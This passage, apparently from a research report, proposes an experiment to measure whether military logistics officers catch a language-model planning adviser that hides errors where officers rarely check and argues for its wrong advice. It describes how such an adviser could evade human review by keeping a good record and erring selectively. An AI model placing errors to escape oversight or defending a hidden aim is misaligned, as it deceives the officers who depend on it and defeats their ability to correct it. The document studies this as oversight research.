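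As in the older experiments, officers will probably check the aid's advice less when they are busy or when the aid has a good record. Selective errors are likely to make this worse, because the aid keeps its good record for longer. The catch rates in existing experiments therefore probably overstate how often officers would catch misaligned advice.

There are also reasons to think officers might notice. Planning software needs some information about what officers check in order to err only where they don't, and software that someone altered once before delivery may have none. Its errors could then fall where people might spot them, such as on a route that a driver knows well. A hidden aim also matters only if it affects events, and repeated shortages in one brigade would eventually make somebody ask why. Most participants in the AFIT experiments had only minutes of practice with the simulator,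 while a logistics officer with ten years' experience might sense that a route is wrong without being able to prove it. Nobody has measured how often that happens with advice designed to look right.

### An experiment with selected errors

To measure the difference, researchers could give three groups of officers the same 200 planning problems and the same language-model adviser. Each group would receive two wrong recommendations, with equally serious consequences. The groups would differ only in where the errors appeared and how they were defended.

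| Group | Where the errors fall | What the adviser does when an officer asks about them |
|---|---|---|
| A | At random | Answers truthfully from the data |
| B | Where officers in a pilot study rarely noticed them | Answers truthfully from the data |
| C | The same places as in B | Argues for the recommendation |

Officers would need access to a source that reveals each error. A separate team of experts with unlimited time should confirm beforehand that the errors can be found, because otherwise a low catch rate might only mean that they were impossible to catch. Officers would also need a realistic reason to hurry and other work to do.

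The design should make Group B catch fewer errors than Group A, so the useful results are the size of that gap and whether officers' trust falls along with their catch rate. If B caught nearly as many errors as A, the services could also use the existing experiments to make rough forecasts for selective errors. If C did much worse than B, results from scripted aids would be a poor guide to how officers respond to any adviser that can argue for its advice.

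Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 25% would take 58 independent judgements of wrong recommendations per group. If each officer saw two wrong recommendations, and the correlation between one officer's judgements was 0.1, each group would need about 32 officers, or 96 in all. If the true rates were 5% and 1%, as in the earlier example where officers check one recommendation in ten, each group would need about 156 officers. The researchers could reduce that number by also requiring every officer to check some recommendations, including the wrong ones. They could then use the logs to measure separately how often officers choose to check and how often they recognise an error when they do.

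The researchers should count the sound recommendations that each group rejects, so that they do not mistake general suspicion for skill at spotting bad advice. At the end, they should also ask the officers whether the adviser seemed to favour a particular outcome and, if so, which one. The answers from Group A, whose adviser had no such aim, would show how often people imagine one. An officer in Group C who caught both errors without identifying the aim would have protected two plans but would probably keep using the adviser for the next 200.
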